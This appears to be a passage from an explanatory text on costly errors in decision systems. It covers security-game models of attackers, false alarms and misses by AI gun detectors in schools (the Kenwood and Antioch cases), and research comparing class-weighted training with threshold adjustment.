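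A successful attack does the defender the same harm at every target. A rational attacker values the targets at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and gets nothing if caught. The defender's best schedule covers them 50%, 50% and 0% of the time, so the attacker expects to gain 0.2 from attacking any of them. By convention, an indifferent attacker chooses the target that is best for the defender, here one of the first two, and succeeds half the time.

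If the defender estimates the values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the first two are 25% too high and the third is completely wrong, but the best coverage is still 50%, 50% and 0%, so the error does no harm. If the estimates are 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22, each is close to the true value, but the best coverage for those estimates is about 47%, 47% and 6%. The real attacker then attacks one of the first two targets and succeeds 53% of the time.

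The reverse mistake does far more harm than an extra three percentage points. If the true values are 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22 and the defender believes they are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the guard never visits the third target. Attacking that target is worth 0.22 to the attacker, compared with 0.195 for either of the others, so the attacker chooses it and always succeeds.

Perrault and colleagues proved a general result for two targets showing that the direction of an error can matter more than its size. Suppose the true values are 0.7 and 0.3, and successful attacks on either target harm the defender equally. With one guard, the best coverage of each target equals its estimated value. A defender who estimates 0.65 and 0.35 will face attacks on the first target, which succeed 35% of the time. A defender who estimates 0.75 and 0.25 will face attacks on the second, which succeed 75% of the time. Both estimates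 are wrong by 0.05 on each target, so a loss function based on squared error gives them the same score.

### Training the model on the defender's result

Perrault and colleagues' remedy, game-focused training, replaces prediction error with an estimate of the defender's expected utility. Each round of training has five steps:

1. A neural network looks at the features of each target, such as animal numbers or distance from the edge of a park, and predicts how likely an attack on it is.
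2. A solver finds the best coverage against those predictions.
3. The program estimates how the real attackers would have responded to that coverage.
4. It calculates the defender's expected utility from the estimated response.
5. It works backwards through the solver to find which changes to the network would raise that utility, and makes a small change in that direction.

The third step is difficult because the records show only how attackers responded to the coverage in place at the time. SUQR can get around this by separating the effect of coverage from the target's own attractiveness. For example, suppose guards covered one target 60% of the time and another 20%, and both suffered equally many attacks. If the weight on coverage is −4, the first target must be e^(4 × 0.4), or about five times, as attractive as the second. With equal coverage, the first target would receive 83% of the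 attacks.

The fifth step requires derivatives. The optimization problem can have several local optima, so Perrault and colleagues approximate it near the solver's solution with a simpler problem whose derivatives are easy to compute.

In simulations, game-focused training did better than the two-stage method when data were scarce or targets had many features, but the two-stage method caught up as the data improved. The team also tested both methods on human choices that Nguyen and colleagues had recorded, with 44 games for each of two settings. Game-focused training earned up to 28% more than the two-stage method with eight targets and five attacks per game to learn from, and up to 66% more with 24 targets and one attack per game. Its predictions were worse, with a cross entropy (a standard measure of prediction error) 2% to 20% higher.

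In the simulations, the game-focused network made smaller errors on the targets that contributed most to the defender's result than on the rest, while the two-stage method's errors did not vary with a target's importance. Perrault and colleagues also tested whether game-focused training did better because it handled uncertainty better. Its lead was larger when the two-stage model was more accurate, the opposite of what that explanation predicts.

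The size of the gains on human data is less certain. The percentages appear to measure improvement over a plan that treats all targets as equally attractive, so they can look large even when both methods improve on it only a little. The eight-target result was on the border of statistical significance. Nobody played against the new plans. The team used SUQR, the same model that the training relies on, to estimate how people would have responded, so the test could not reveal a mistake in SUQR.

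### Records from a single schedule

Game-focused training changes the loss function, but it can't add information missing from the records. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Sinha, Kar and Tambe, 2015) gave another explanation for why some models predict attacks well but lead to poor defences. The data may contain many attacks against only a few defence strategies, when the planner needs to know how attackers respond to many different strategies.

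In the example of the two equally attacked targets, if the weight on coverage is −8 instead of −4, the first target must be about 25 times as attractive as the second and would receive 96% of attacks under equal coverage. Both weights fit the records perfectly. A million more attacks under the same schedule would not show which is right, but a modest number under a different schedule could. Perrault and colleagues' method also depends on data from more than one schedule, because it takes the weight on coverage as known, and estimating that weight requires observing how attackers respond to different coverage of the same targets.

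More flexible models have the same requirement. Sinha and colleagues tried one that assumes only that small changes in coverage produce small changes in behaviour. It predicted poaching in Queen Elizabeth National Park better than SUQR did, but such models need more data. Żychowski and Mańdziuk trained a neural network to predict the defender's payoff directly, without choosing a theory of how attackers think. For each of their 90 simulated games, they used 5,000 examples with randomly generated defence strategies. These random strategies provide the variety that Sinha and colleagues call for, but no police force would try thousands of random schedules to get it.

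### Planning for too strong an attacker

Planning for a perfectly rational attacker is a poor safeguard against this uncertainty. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the perfect-rationality plan had some of the lowest worst-case results because it neglected gates that a rational attacker would ignore. A plan called Maximin, which assumes that the attacker will pick whichever gate is worst for the defender, generally had the best worst case, but it earned significantly less on average than the quantal response plans in all seven sets of payoffs.

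Planners can also overestimate what an attacker knows. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) trained software agents to defend a simulated network of 50 machines against ransomware attackers that were also learning. One defender trained against an attacker that could see only the machines it controlled and their neighbours, and the other against an attacker with the same view of the network as the defender.

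Each defender did relatively better in the setting it had trained for, but the one trained against the all-seeing attacker did worse on average. It also reacted more drastically, using 41.85% of its actions to restore a machine to its original state, compared with 33.4% for the other defender. Restoring was the most heavily penalized action. Galinkin and colleagues conclude that defenders who overestimate an attacker overreact to false alarms.

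Part of this drop in performance may come from the training method. The pessimistic defender settled early on a strategy that kept its losses small and stopped exploring ways to win, and longer training made it worse. A planner that could solve the game exactly might have a smaller drop under the same assumption.

*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, August 2026) measured how much a defender loses by making wrong assumptions about an attacker's rationality. In its game, the defender places decoys on a computer network and the attacker chooses a machine. The paper compared a plan for a perfectly rational attacker with one based on quantal response, then tested both against attackers that matched neither assumption.

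The perfect-rationality plan had the same weakness as the coverage in the three-target example. In the main game, with 16 machines, it left five servers equally attractive to the attacker and relied on the attacker choosing the one best for the defender, which would give a utility of −76.92. An attacker who makes even slight errors spreads attacks evenly over the five, which lowered the utility to about −77.45. With an older system for scoring vulnerabilities, the drop was much larger, from −63.1 to about −80. In that game, the quantal response plan had a utility of −65.5 against the attacker it assumed.

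Quantal response performed better in all 144 combinations of assumed and actual λ, across four games. But in the main game the gain was only 0.03 to 0.49 points on a utility of about −77, or less than 1%. The paper's headline gains of 46% to 175%, which come from a separate test of 25 parameter settings, do not match these figures.

Rahman and colleagues also tested a single quantal response plan against 18 attackers, most of which followed a rule other than quantal response. It did better than the perfect-rationality plan against 12 and about the same against two. It did worse, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against the other four, which always or usually picked the single best target. Allowing for mistakes therefore did little harm in this game, even when the attacker made almost none. On a smaller network, a moderately confused attacker did the most damage. The defender's best possible utility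 was −51.19 when λ was 0.5, compared with −48.94 against a perfectly rational attacker.

Human attackers are harder to place in these tests. Rahman and colleagues suggest a default λ of 5 and cite human experiments that typically found values between 0.5 and 2. But λ multiplies the payoffs, so its values can only be compared between games if the size of the payoffs is taken into account. Payoffs in the human experiments ran from −10 to 10, while a successful attack in the decoy game can be worth around 100. If the same relative differences in payoff produced the same mistakes, an intelligence expert with a λ of 0.91 in the gate game would have a λ of roughly 0.1 in the decoy game. The lowest λ in the 144 comparisons was 0.5, so the comparisons may not include an attacker as error-prone as the people who played the gate game.

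## Gun detection in schools and the choice between false alarms and misses

Someone has to decide how closely an object must resemble a gun before a camera-based detector raises an alarm, much as planners of airport patrols have to assign a number to the harm that a successful attack on each target would do. Schools buy these detectors to prevent shootings, and presumably also want to avoid sending armed police to confront unarmed pupils. The proxy objective, flagging anything on camera that looks like a gun, is narrower. One product, Omnilert Gun Detect, flagged a teenager with a bag of chips in Maryland and missed a pistol in Tennessee. Omnilert says the product worked properly both times.

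### From camera image to police call

The software runs on a school's existing security cameras and searches the images for people and the objects around them. It draws a box around a possible gun and gives the probability that it is one, according to WTVF's *No metal detectors were in place during the shooting*. Several people then handle the alert, as Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?*:

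1. If the score reaches a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image.
2. If they see a possible threat, they forward it to the school's security staff, often with video and an enlarged picture.
3. The security staff decide whether the police need to come.

Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced the system in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by spring 2024. The district's safety department handles the third step, validating or cancelling each alert. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only for their information, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

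Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education later examined how many alerts got through each step. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. For every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police. Matthews cautions that the rest were not all simple mistakes, since some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. These figures do not measure how many guns the software missed.

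### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, aged 16, was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School while he and three friends waited for a ride home from football practice. The district's statement gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it. |
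| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after hours, the officer calls the local precinct. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

The safety officials caught the mistake within two minutes, 17 minutes before the police arrived. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the inspector general's report, the principal noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the school grounds.

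*School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the lawsuit that the four students later filed, which gives the most detailed description of the police stop. The lawsuit alleges that eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, then ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The officers found no weapon. One officer allegedly said, "It's the Omnilert."

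### What the inspector general found

The inspector general's office concluded that the software had set off the alert in reaction to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not just to the chip bag. His hand was near hip level, and the item in it stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Matthews adds that the item's reflective surface contributed, which is consistent with the company's explanation that the lighting on the bag made it look like a gun.

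The office also investigated complaints that the software targeted students of colour, and found no bias. The reported reason is that the software analyses moving objects and does not consider race or gender, but that doesn't rule out bias. The predictive policing algorithm tested on Oakland's records had no information about race either, yet it would have targeted Black residents more often. A gun detector could likewise make more mistakes about dark-skinned hands in poor light, or in schools with older cameras. To find out, investigators would need to compare false alarms per hour of footage across groups of students and types of camera. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also suggested that the principal might not have called the police about white students, which an audit of the software couldn't settle.

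The findings on training and procedure were more critical. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance logs to prove it. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them in the police department. Someone who enlarged the image on a phone could easily overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The office also found that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. It recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train school executives and police twice a year. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations.

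### The lawsuit of November 2026

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and a court order that would stop the county and its schools from using the system until they have adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. According to *Omnilert*, the case page published by their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the students accuse the company of negligence and the police of unlawful searches. They also allege that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether the alert was still active. None of these claims has been proved in court. Eberhart (2026) observes in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* that the case could help decide whether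 a vendor has to pay for its product's mistakes.

The complaint alleges that the software reported a 90% probability of a gun. If its scores were accurate probabilities, nine in ten alerts with that score would involve a real gun. If 12 of 1,000 forwarded alerts had that score, about 11 of them would involve guns, but fewer than ten in 1,000 required a call to the police. Such high scores may have been very rare, the scores may not have been accurate probabilities, or some alerts may have been for real guns that needed no police call, such as a school officer's own pistol. The district could check by comparing past scores with what reviewers found. Without that check, showing "90%" to a principal invites the base-rate fallacy.

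### Why the system missed the gun at Antioch

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed Josselin Corea Escalante, 16, and then himself. The school district had spent about $1 million on the Omnilert gun detection system and had introduced it at all its schools a year earlier, but the system raised no alarm about his pistol.

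The district and the company explain this differently. A district spokesman said that the shooter was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said that the gun was not visible. The company later told WPLN News that the district had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that a cafeteria camera with the software was pointing at a different part of the room. The same camera later detected guns that police officers had drawn, which is evidence that the software was running.

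Both sides agree that no monitored camera had a usable view of the gun. The company's version is more specific, but a student wounded in the shooting is suing Omnilert, so the company has a reason to blame the placement of the software. The footage should show who is right, which matters for choosing a threshold. No threshold would have helped if the gun was outside the picture. If it was in the picture but too small to recognise, a lower threshold might have caught it, but would also have caused more false alarms elsewhere.

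By the company's account, the most important decision was how many cameras to cover. If a gun were equally likely to appear on any camera in the school, perfect software on a quarter of the cameras would still miss three out of four guns. The district has since added the software to more cameras. The survivor's lawsuit alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting and distance limit the software.

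Omnilert believes the shooter kept the pistol hidden until he used it, so better coverage might not have given anyone time to act. In Musa's CNN report, *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, Fraser says that detection takes less than a second and that an emergency response usually starts within 20 seconds. An alert at the first shot may bring help sooner, but it can't prevent that shot.

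### "Operated as designed"

After Kenwood, Omnilert maintained that the system had operated as designed, because it had detected a possible threat and passed it to people for review. School officials said much the same. After Antioch, the company said that the system "did not malfunction in any way". Both company statements may well be true, but they describe performance on the proxy objective. By that standard, a false alarm is a success if someone reviews it, and a miss is not a failure if the gun was out of view. That standard is reasonable for an engineer looking for software bugs, but a school board that wants to know whether its pupils are safer needs one that counts guns found in time and pupils wrongly confronted.

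Such a standard would include a limit on false alarms for each real gun. The district's statement on Kenwood explains who validates and cancels alerts, but it doesn't include a limit, the threshold or the name of whoever chose the threshold. Press accounts of the inspector general's findings don't include them either. The Baltimore Banner reports thousands of alerts in two years. If nobody wrote down a limit, the district can't tell whether that is more than it meant to accept.

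The alert figures allow a rough inference, because the best threshold is the harm from a false alarm divided by the combined harm from a false alarm and a miss. If fewer than 1% of the alerts the district reviews warrant a police call, reviewing them makes sense only if a miss is more than about 99 times as harmful as a review. That seems easy to justify, since a review takes a minute or two and a miss could lead to deaths.

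Sending armed officers is a different decision, and a false alarm does much more harm. Suppose a wasted review does 1 unit of harm, an armed response to a harmless pupil does 1,000, and a shooting does 100,000. A miss adds only the part of the shooting's harm that a response would have prevented, so the right thresholds depend on how much the police could do in time.

| Share of the harm that a response prevents | Threshold for a review | Threshold for an armed response |
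|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 50% |

The figures are invented, but any plausible ones would require much stronger evidence for calling the police than for alerting a reviewer. The district's written procedure reflected this difference by requiring a person to validate each alert before anyone called the police. In practice, the original alert went to people who could start an armed response without that validation.

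A board that especially fears a massacre might reasonably choose lower thresholds than these averages imply. But concern about the worst outcomes does not necessarily favour more alarms, because a false alarm can also end in a death if an officer shoots an unarmed pupil. According to Simpson's summary of the complaint, the boys at Kenwood feared that one wrong move could get them killed.

### Evolv's scanners and the sensitivity setting

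Within a week of the shooting, the Nashville district announced that Antioch High would try scanners made by Evolv, another security company. Students walk between shoulder-height posts, and staff search anyone the system flags (Nashville Scene, 2025). Unlike a camera, the scanner looks for hidden weapons. The district has since installed a second detection system, which WPLN News identifies as Evolv's, in all its middle and high schools.

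The US Federal Trade Commission sued Evolv in 2024, accusing the company of falsely claiming that its scanners detect all weapons and are more accurate and efficient than ordinary metal detectors. Evolv settled the case, Musa reports, so no court ruled on those claims. A buyer who believes that a scanner finds every weapon has no reason to ask how each sensitivity setting trades missed weapons against false alarms.

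Raising a scanner's sensitivity has the same effect as lowering a detector's threshold. Suppose 1,000 students enter a school each morning and, on average, one in 10,000 carries a knife. Over 100 school days, the scanner would check 100,000 entries, ten of them with knives. With invented but simple error rates, two settings might compare like this:

| Setting | Knives found | Knives missed | Harmless students searched |
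|---|---|---|---|
| Low: catches 70% of knives, flags 5% of harmless students | 7 | 3 | 5,000 |
| High: catches 90% of knives, flags 40% of harmless students | 9 | 1 | 40,000 |

The high setting finds two more knives but requires 35,000 extra searches, or 17,500 for each additional knife. At 30 seconds a search, staff would spend 3 hours 20 minutes on searches every morning instead of 25 minutes. If the school did not hire more people, staff would have to search less carefully and might miss some of the knives that the scanner had flagged. A school may still prefer the high setting, but whoever chooses it is deciding how many extra searches are justified to find one more knife, and they can't work that out from a vendor's accuracy figure.

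### The Hempfield pilot

During a trial at Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania, the Wi-AI weapons detector raised false alarms because it had trouble distinguishing weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school was one of several in the state that agreed to help train Wi-AI, which is made by CurvePoint, a company spun out of Carnegie Mellon University. Sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and the software looks for patterns associated with weapons.

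The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI its main security system. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," said the superintendent, Mark Holtzman. CurvePoint's chief executive blamed "environmental challenges" and said Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment. The school switched the system off, and the district will get its money back.

The target was poor, since a system that never raised an alarm would easily beat it. A system that checked 1,000 students with 95% accuracy would be wrong about 50 of them, nearly always by raising a false alarm. Hempfield might have reached 95% and still had a detector it couldn't use.

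The trial limited the damage because Hempfield kept its older walk-through detectors and never came to depend on the new system. False alarms are easier to find in a trial than misses, since hundreds of harmless bags come in every morning. To measure misses, a school would have to send test weapons past the sensors, because waiting for real ones could take years.

### Human review and deterrence

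Supporters of gun detection can argue that false alarms cost little and do little harm as long as people check them. Baltimore County's figures partly support this. Omnilert's staff removed most of the flagged objects, and the district's reviewers cancelled the Kenwood alert in two minutes. Matthews reports that the monitoring service costs about $5 per student a year. County councilman Julian Jones said that school and police officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert captured information that helped prevent bad outcomes, though the district's statement gives no details.

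But review protects students only if the reviewers' decision is final. Suppose one alert in 1,000 leads to a police response even though reviewers cancelled it. A district with 2,000 alerts should then expect two such responses, and has an 86% chance of at least one. A lower threshold produces more alerts and so more chances for this to happen. Reviewers may also grow careless when nearly every alert is harmless, as Axelsson feared for network operators.

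The case for deterrence is weaker. Someone who expects cameras to spot a gun might leave it at home, but a person who plans to keep it hidden until the last moment has little reason to worry about them. An early warning could help if an intruder walked the halls with a drawn gun, which a Nashville district spokesman said would set off an alert. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union therefore went too far when he told CNN that such systems have "zero chance of actually preventing a school shooting". But he and Marc Zimmerman, a researcher on firearm injuries at the University of Michigan, said in early 2025 that no data showed that the software prevents school shootings. An unmeasured benefit can't justify an unlimited number of armed responses, though it may justify some reviews that take little effort.

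### Was Kenwood an organisational failure?

The district blames communication more than software. By its account, the alert had been dealt with by 7:06 p.m., and the police came because the principal didn't know it had been cancelled. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses Omnilert but sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its director of school safety said in an article reposted by FOP Lodge 4. He said Charles County had had no false positives, but that is hard to compare with Baltimore County's record without knowing whether he counted alerts that reviewers cancelled.

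The objection is right about the immediate cause. The district decided who received Omnilert's notifications, and Charles County's arrangement would probably have prevented the police stop with the same software and threshold. But this does not rule out problems with the product. Omnilert's monitoring staff had already forwarded the image, and the inspector general found that the design of the company's notifications could make people overlook a cancellation.

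On 7 November 2025, 18 days after the false alarm at Kenwood, police searched Parkville High School, in the same county, after Omnilert reported a possible gun. Staff moved students to a supervised area and officers found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267*. Miscommunication does not necessarily explain this false alarm. If reviewers validated the alert, the search could have happened even though everyone followed the procedure correctly.

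The students' lawyers recommend that police dispatch systems log cancellations automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers learn when a call began with an AI alert. These changes would have addressed the failure at Kenwood without making the detector less sensitive. Maryland is now studying weapon detection across its public middle and high schools. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) defines the task as finding ways to detect deadly weapons and report them rapidly to the police. At Kenwood, the police received the report but needed to receive the cancellation just as quickly.

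## Building the cost of errors into training

A school district that has decided how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can use that ratio to set its detector's threshold. Alternatively, the developer can build the ratio into the loss function and retrain the detector. Experiments suggest that retraining often works no better than adjusting an ordinary detector after training, and sometimes works worse. Many engineers retrain, though, and it looks like the surer way to bring the proxy objective closer to the intended one.

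### Weights, copies and thresholds

Most models that output probabilities learn by minimising log loss. The penalty for each answer is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct class. For a hostile event, the penalty is 0.105 if the model gave a 90% chance that it was hostile and 2.303 if it gave 10%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, engineers can multiply the penalty on every hostile event by 99.

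Resampling has a similar effect but changes the data, for example by repeating each hostile event 99 times or discarding most of the harmless ones. SMOTE, a popular version, creates artificial examples between a real rare event and one of its nearest neighbours of the same class. *ST-GAT* (2026), a study of intrusion detection, warns that if the rare class is small and noisy, these examples may be near-copies of real events or may fall among events of another class, where they are in effect mislabelled.

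Engineers often weight classes of events by rarity instead of by the cost of errors. A common formula sets each class's weight to the total number of events divided by the product of the number of classes and the number of events in that class. With two classes and 100 hostile events in a million, each hostile event gets a weight of 5,000 and each harmless one about 0.5. At the default threshold of 0.5, the detector behaves as if a miss cost 9,999 times as much as a false alarm, although the engineers may only have wanted to stop it from ignoring attacks.

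The alternative is to train without weights and adjust the output. If the model estimates that an event has probability q of being hostile, the matching prediction under a 99-to-1 weighting is

99q ÷ (99q + 1 − q).

This turns 1% into 50%, so flagging events with an adjusted score of at least 0.5 is the same as flagging those with an original probability of at least 0.01, the threshold the formula gives for these costs. If both models had learned equally well, they would make the same decisions. The unweighted model is also easier to maintain, because if the costs change, its owner only has to change the threshold.

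### The experiments with X-rays and photographs

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two models learn equally well. They used chest X-rays and small photographs, not security data.

The team kept 91,324 X-rays from a public collection, each with a single label, either one disease or "no finding". They trained a 121-layer neural network to assign each image to one of these classes. In each experiment, they gave one disease 99 times the weight of any other class. They ran a similar test on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photograph collections with a transformer, a newer kind of neural network. In that test they emphasised the hardest class to recognise in each collection, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

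For each emphasised class, the team trained five models with the weights and five without. They then adjusted the unweighted models' predictions with the formula above, extended to many classes. They scored both sets on test images by the weighted log loss, which weighted training is supposed to minimise, and scaled the weights so that both methods started from the same expected loss. The table shows the average loss over the five runs, where lower is better.

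| Emphasised class | Share of images | Weighted training | Unweighted, then adjusted | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 1.2% | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 2.4% | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration (cloudy areas in the lung) | 10.5% | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
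| Maple tree, CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

The models trained without weights did better on average in every row. In every row except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted models also beat the best of the five weighted ones. Weighting the X-ray classes by rarity gave a similar result, with adjustment reducing the loss by 3.7%.

The effect on final decisions was smaller, because a decision changes only when a better probability moves an image from one class to another. Adjustment improved the decision score by 5.8% for pneumonia and 2.3% for pneumothorax, but not at all for cardiomegaly or infiltration. The loss for cats was already tiny, and the 27.3% reduction improved decisions by only 0.1%.

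Autor and colleagues reported each model at the point in training where it did best on the test images, which inflates the results of both methods. This choice can't explain the pneumonia result, since the adjusted models had lower loss at every stage of training in every run. But pneumonia is so rare that the test set probably contained only 50 or 60 cases, so a few images could noticeably change the score for decisions.

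Two other results limit what a security engineer can take from the study. Weighted training clearly beat unweighted training when nobody adjusted the unweighted output, so a team that will leave the threshold at 0.5 should use weights. Three of the four researchers had also earlier trained models only to separate pneumonia from everything else, the same kind of two-way choice that many security detectors make. In that work, the advantage of adjustment was statistically significant but small.

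### Learning and choosing

Autor and colleagues explain their result by treating a classifier as if it both learned how probable each class is and chose what to report based on those probabilities and the loss function. Weighting corrects the choice by pushing reports towards the class that is worse to miss. But it also changes how much the loss falls when the model learns something new, which they call the incentive to learn. Training adjusts a network to lower the loss, so a distinction that barely lowers it has little influence on the network.

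A two-class example shows how large the effect can be. Give hostile events a weight of 1.98 and harmless ones 0.02, which is a ratio of 99 to 1 with an average of 1. Suppose a detector can tell only that a certain kind of event has a 50% chance of being hostile. Under the weighted loss its best report is 99%, and its average loss is

0.5 × 1.98 × −ln(0.99) + 0.5 × 0.02 × −ln(0.01) = 0.056.

Without weights, the best report is 50% and the loss is 0.693. Suppose the detector finds a feature that splits these events into two equal groups, one with a 10% chance of being hostile and the other with a 90% chance. The best reports under the weighted loss become 91.7% and 99.9%, and the loss falls only to 0.039. The unweighted loss falls to 0.325. The table compares this discovery with one about events that are rarely hostile.

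| What the detector learns | Fall in unweighted loss | Fall in weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| To split events with a 50% chance into 10% and 90% | 0.368 | 0.017 |
| To split events with a 1% chance into 0.1% and 1.9% | 0.0050 | 0.0057 |

The first discovery lowers the loss about a twentieth as much with weights as without them. Autor and colleagues argue that making both weights larger would not help, because engineers would normally have to take smaller training steps to compensate.

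The weighted loss is arguably right to give the first discovery so little credit. An owner with these costs responds to anything above 1%, so the detector would flag both groups anyway. The second discovery changes what the owner should do, and weighting makes it slightly more valuable. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting strengthens the incentive at extreme probabilities, and that it might work best where the early stages of learning are very easy.

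Their explanation therefore depends on how networks learn. Features that separate 10% from 90% early in training may later help to separate 0.1% from 1.9%. If training gives little reward for finding these features, the network may end up with worse features for every purpose. The results are consistent with this account, but the experiments did not examine the features.

Another, simpler explanation is that weighting makes training depend on fewer examples. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, about 92% of the total weight fell on the tenth of the images that showed cats. In CIFAR-100, half of it fell on the 1% that showed maple trees. Estimates based mainly on a few images are noisier. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because it predicts that unweighted models would do better even without adjustment, which they do not. That argument is inconclusive, since an unadjusted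 model could contain better information and still do worse because its outputs are on the wrong scale. Which explanation is right matters in practice because more data should reduce noise but might not fix a weak incentive.

### Tests on fraud data

Fraud detection is closer to the security problem. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, trained XGBoost on IEEE-CIS, a set of about 590,000 real online transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. Wu trained the models on earlier transactions and tested them on later ones. Weighting each fraud about 29 times as heavily as a legitimate purchase reduced average precision, which measures how well a model ranks frauds above other transactions, from 0.548 to 0.513. Changing the threshold could not recover this loss, because average precision depends only on the order of the scores. The weighted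 model had learned a worse ranking, as Autor and colleagues' account would predict, this time with only two classes. A second program, LightGBM, gave nearly the same result.

Wu notes that weights can also change how strongly XGBoost guards against overfitting, so the test does not isolate the incentive to learn. On Sparkov, an easier synthetic dataset, average precision hardly changed, but weighting helped in one respect, raising fraud's share of the money in the highest-scoring 1% of transactions from 47% to 58%.

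Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize*, compared the methods on nine public datasets, two on card fraud and the rest on marketing, lost customers and credit. Both the costs and the cost-based thresholds varied from case to case. The team measured savings relative to the cheaper of two trivial policies, flagging everything or flagging nothing. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that only matches the cheaper policy scores 0.

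| Model | Unweighted, threshold 0.5 | Unweighted, cost threshold | Weighted, threshold 0.5 | Weighted, cost threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Neural network | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Ignoring costs (the first column of results) was the worst policy, or close to it, for the neural network and gradient boosting. Using costs once, either in training or in the decision threshold, worked much better. The two methods performed almost equally for logistic regression and the neural network, but the cost threshold was clearly better for gradient boosting.

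The last column shows what happens when engineers count the costs twice, once in the training weights and again in the threshold. With a 99-to-1 ratio, a threshold of 0.01 on a weighted model's output corresponds to a true probability of about 1 in 9,800, whereas the costs justify an alarm only at 1 in 100 or higher, so the detector would raise an alarm at almost anything. This mistake is easy to make if one team trains the model and another sets the threshold. Recalibrating the weighted models so that their scores matched observed frequencies brought their savings with the cost threshold back to 0.36 or 0.37.

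However, results from one dataset may not hold on others. In *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, Musayev (2026) began with a well-known set of 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. A random forest with no weights and the default threshold had an F1 of 0.861. Moving the threshold did not raise the score, and adding class weights or SMOTE lowered it. But on 45 other tasks, 30 of them synthetic, the random forest gained more from moving the threshold than any other model did, with an average F1 increase of 0.101. Across all the models, moving the threshold alone raised F1 by 0.059, class weights with a tuned threshold by 0.055, and SMOTE with a tuned threshold by 0.076. Much of SMOTE's advantage came from one type of neural network. F1 does not use the owner's costs, so these results show only how well each method copes with rare classes.

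### When later adjustment should fail

A threshold based on costs needs accurate probabilities. Some models are too simple to give accurate probabilities everywhere, so it matters where they are accurate. Logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary between classes, was the only model in Vanderschueren and colleagues' comparison that saved more when trained on costs, given a well-chosen threshold. Its savings rose only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.38. They cite theoretical work showing that training on costs can work better when the model's form does not fit the data.

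Poor probabilities from a more flexible model can often be corrected. *A Calibrated and Explainable Bimodal Machine Learning Framework for Hybrid Intrusion Detection* (2026) used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases from a model's scores to observed frequencies. Lowering the threshold for cross-site scripting to 0.30 then raised recall from 0.40 to 0.64. The reported false-alarm rate was below 1%, which could still be too high on a busy network.

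Weighting and resampling can distort a model's predicted probabilities. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that, in ensembles of decision trees, discarding common cases damaged calibration about ten times as much as SMOTE did, while class weights did very little damage. In Vanderschueren and colleagues' tests, weights did substantial damage, so the effect seems to depend on the model. Both studies found that recalibration largely repaired the damage. Musayev found almost no correlation between calibration error and the benefit of threshold tuning, so engineers can't use that error to decide whether to move the threshold.

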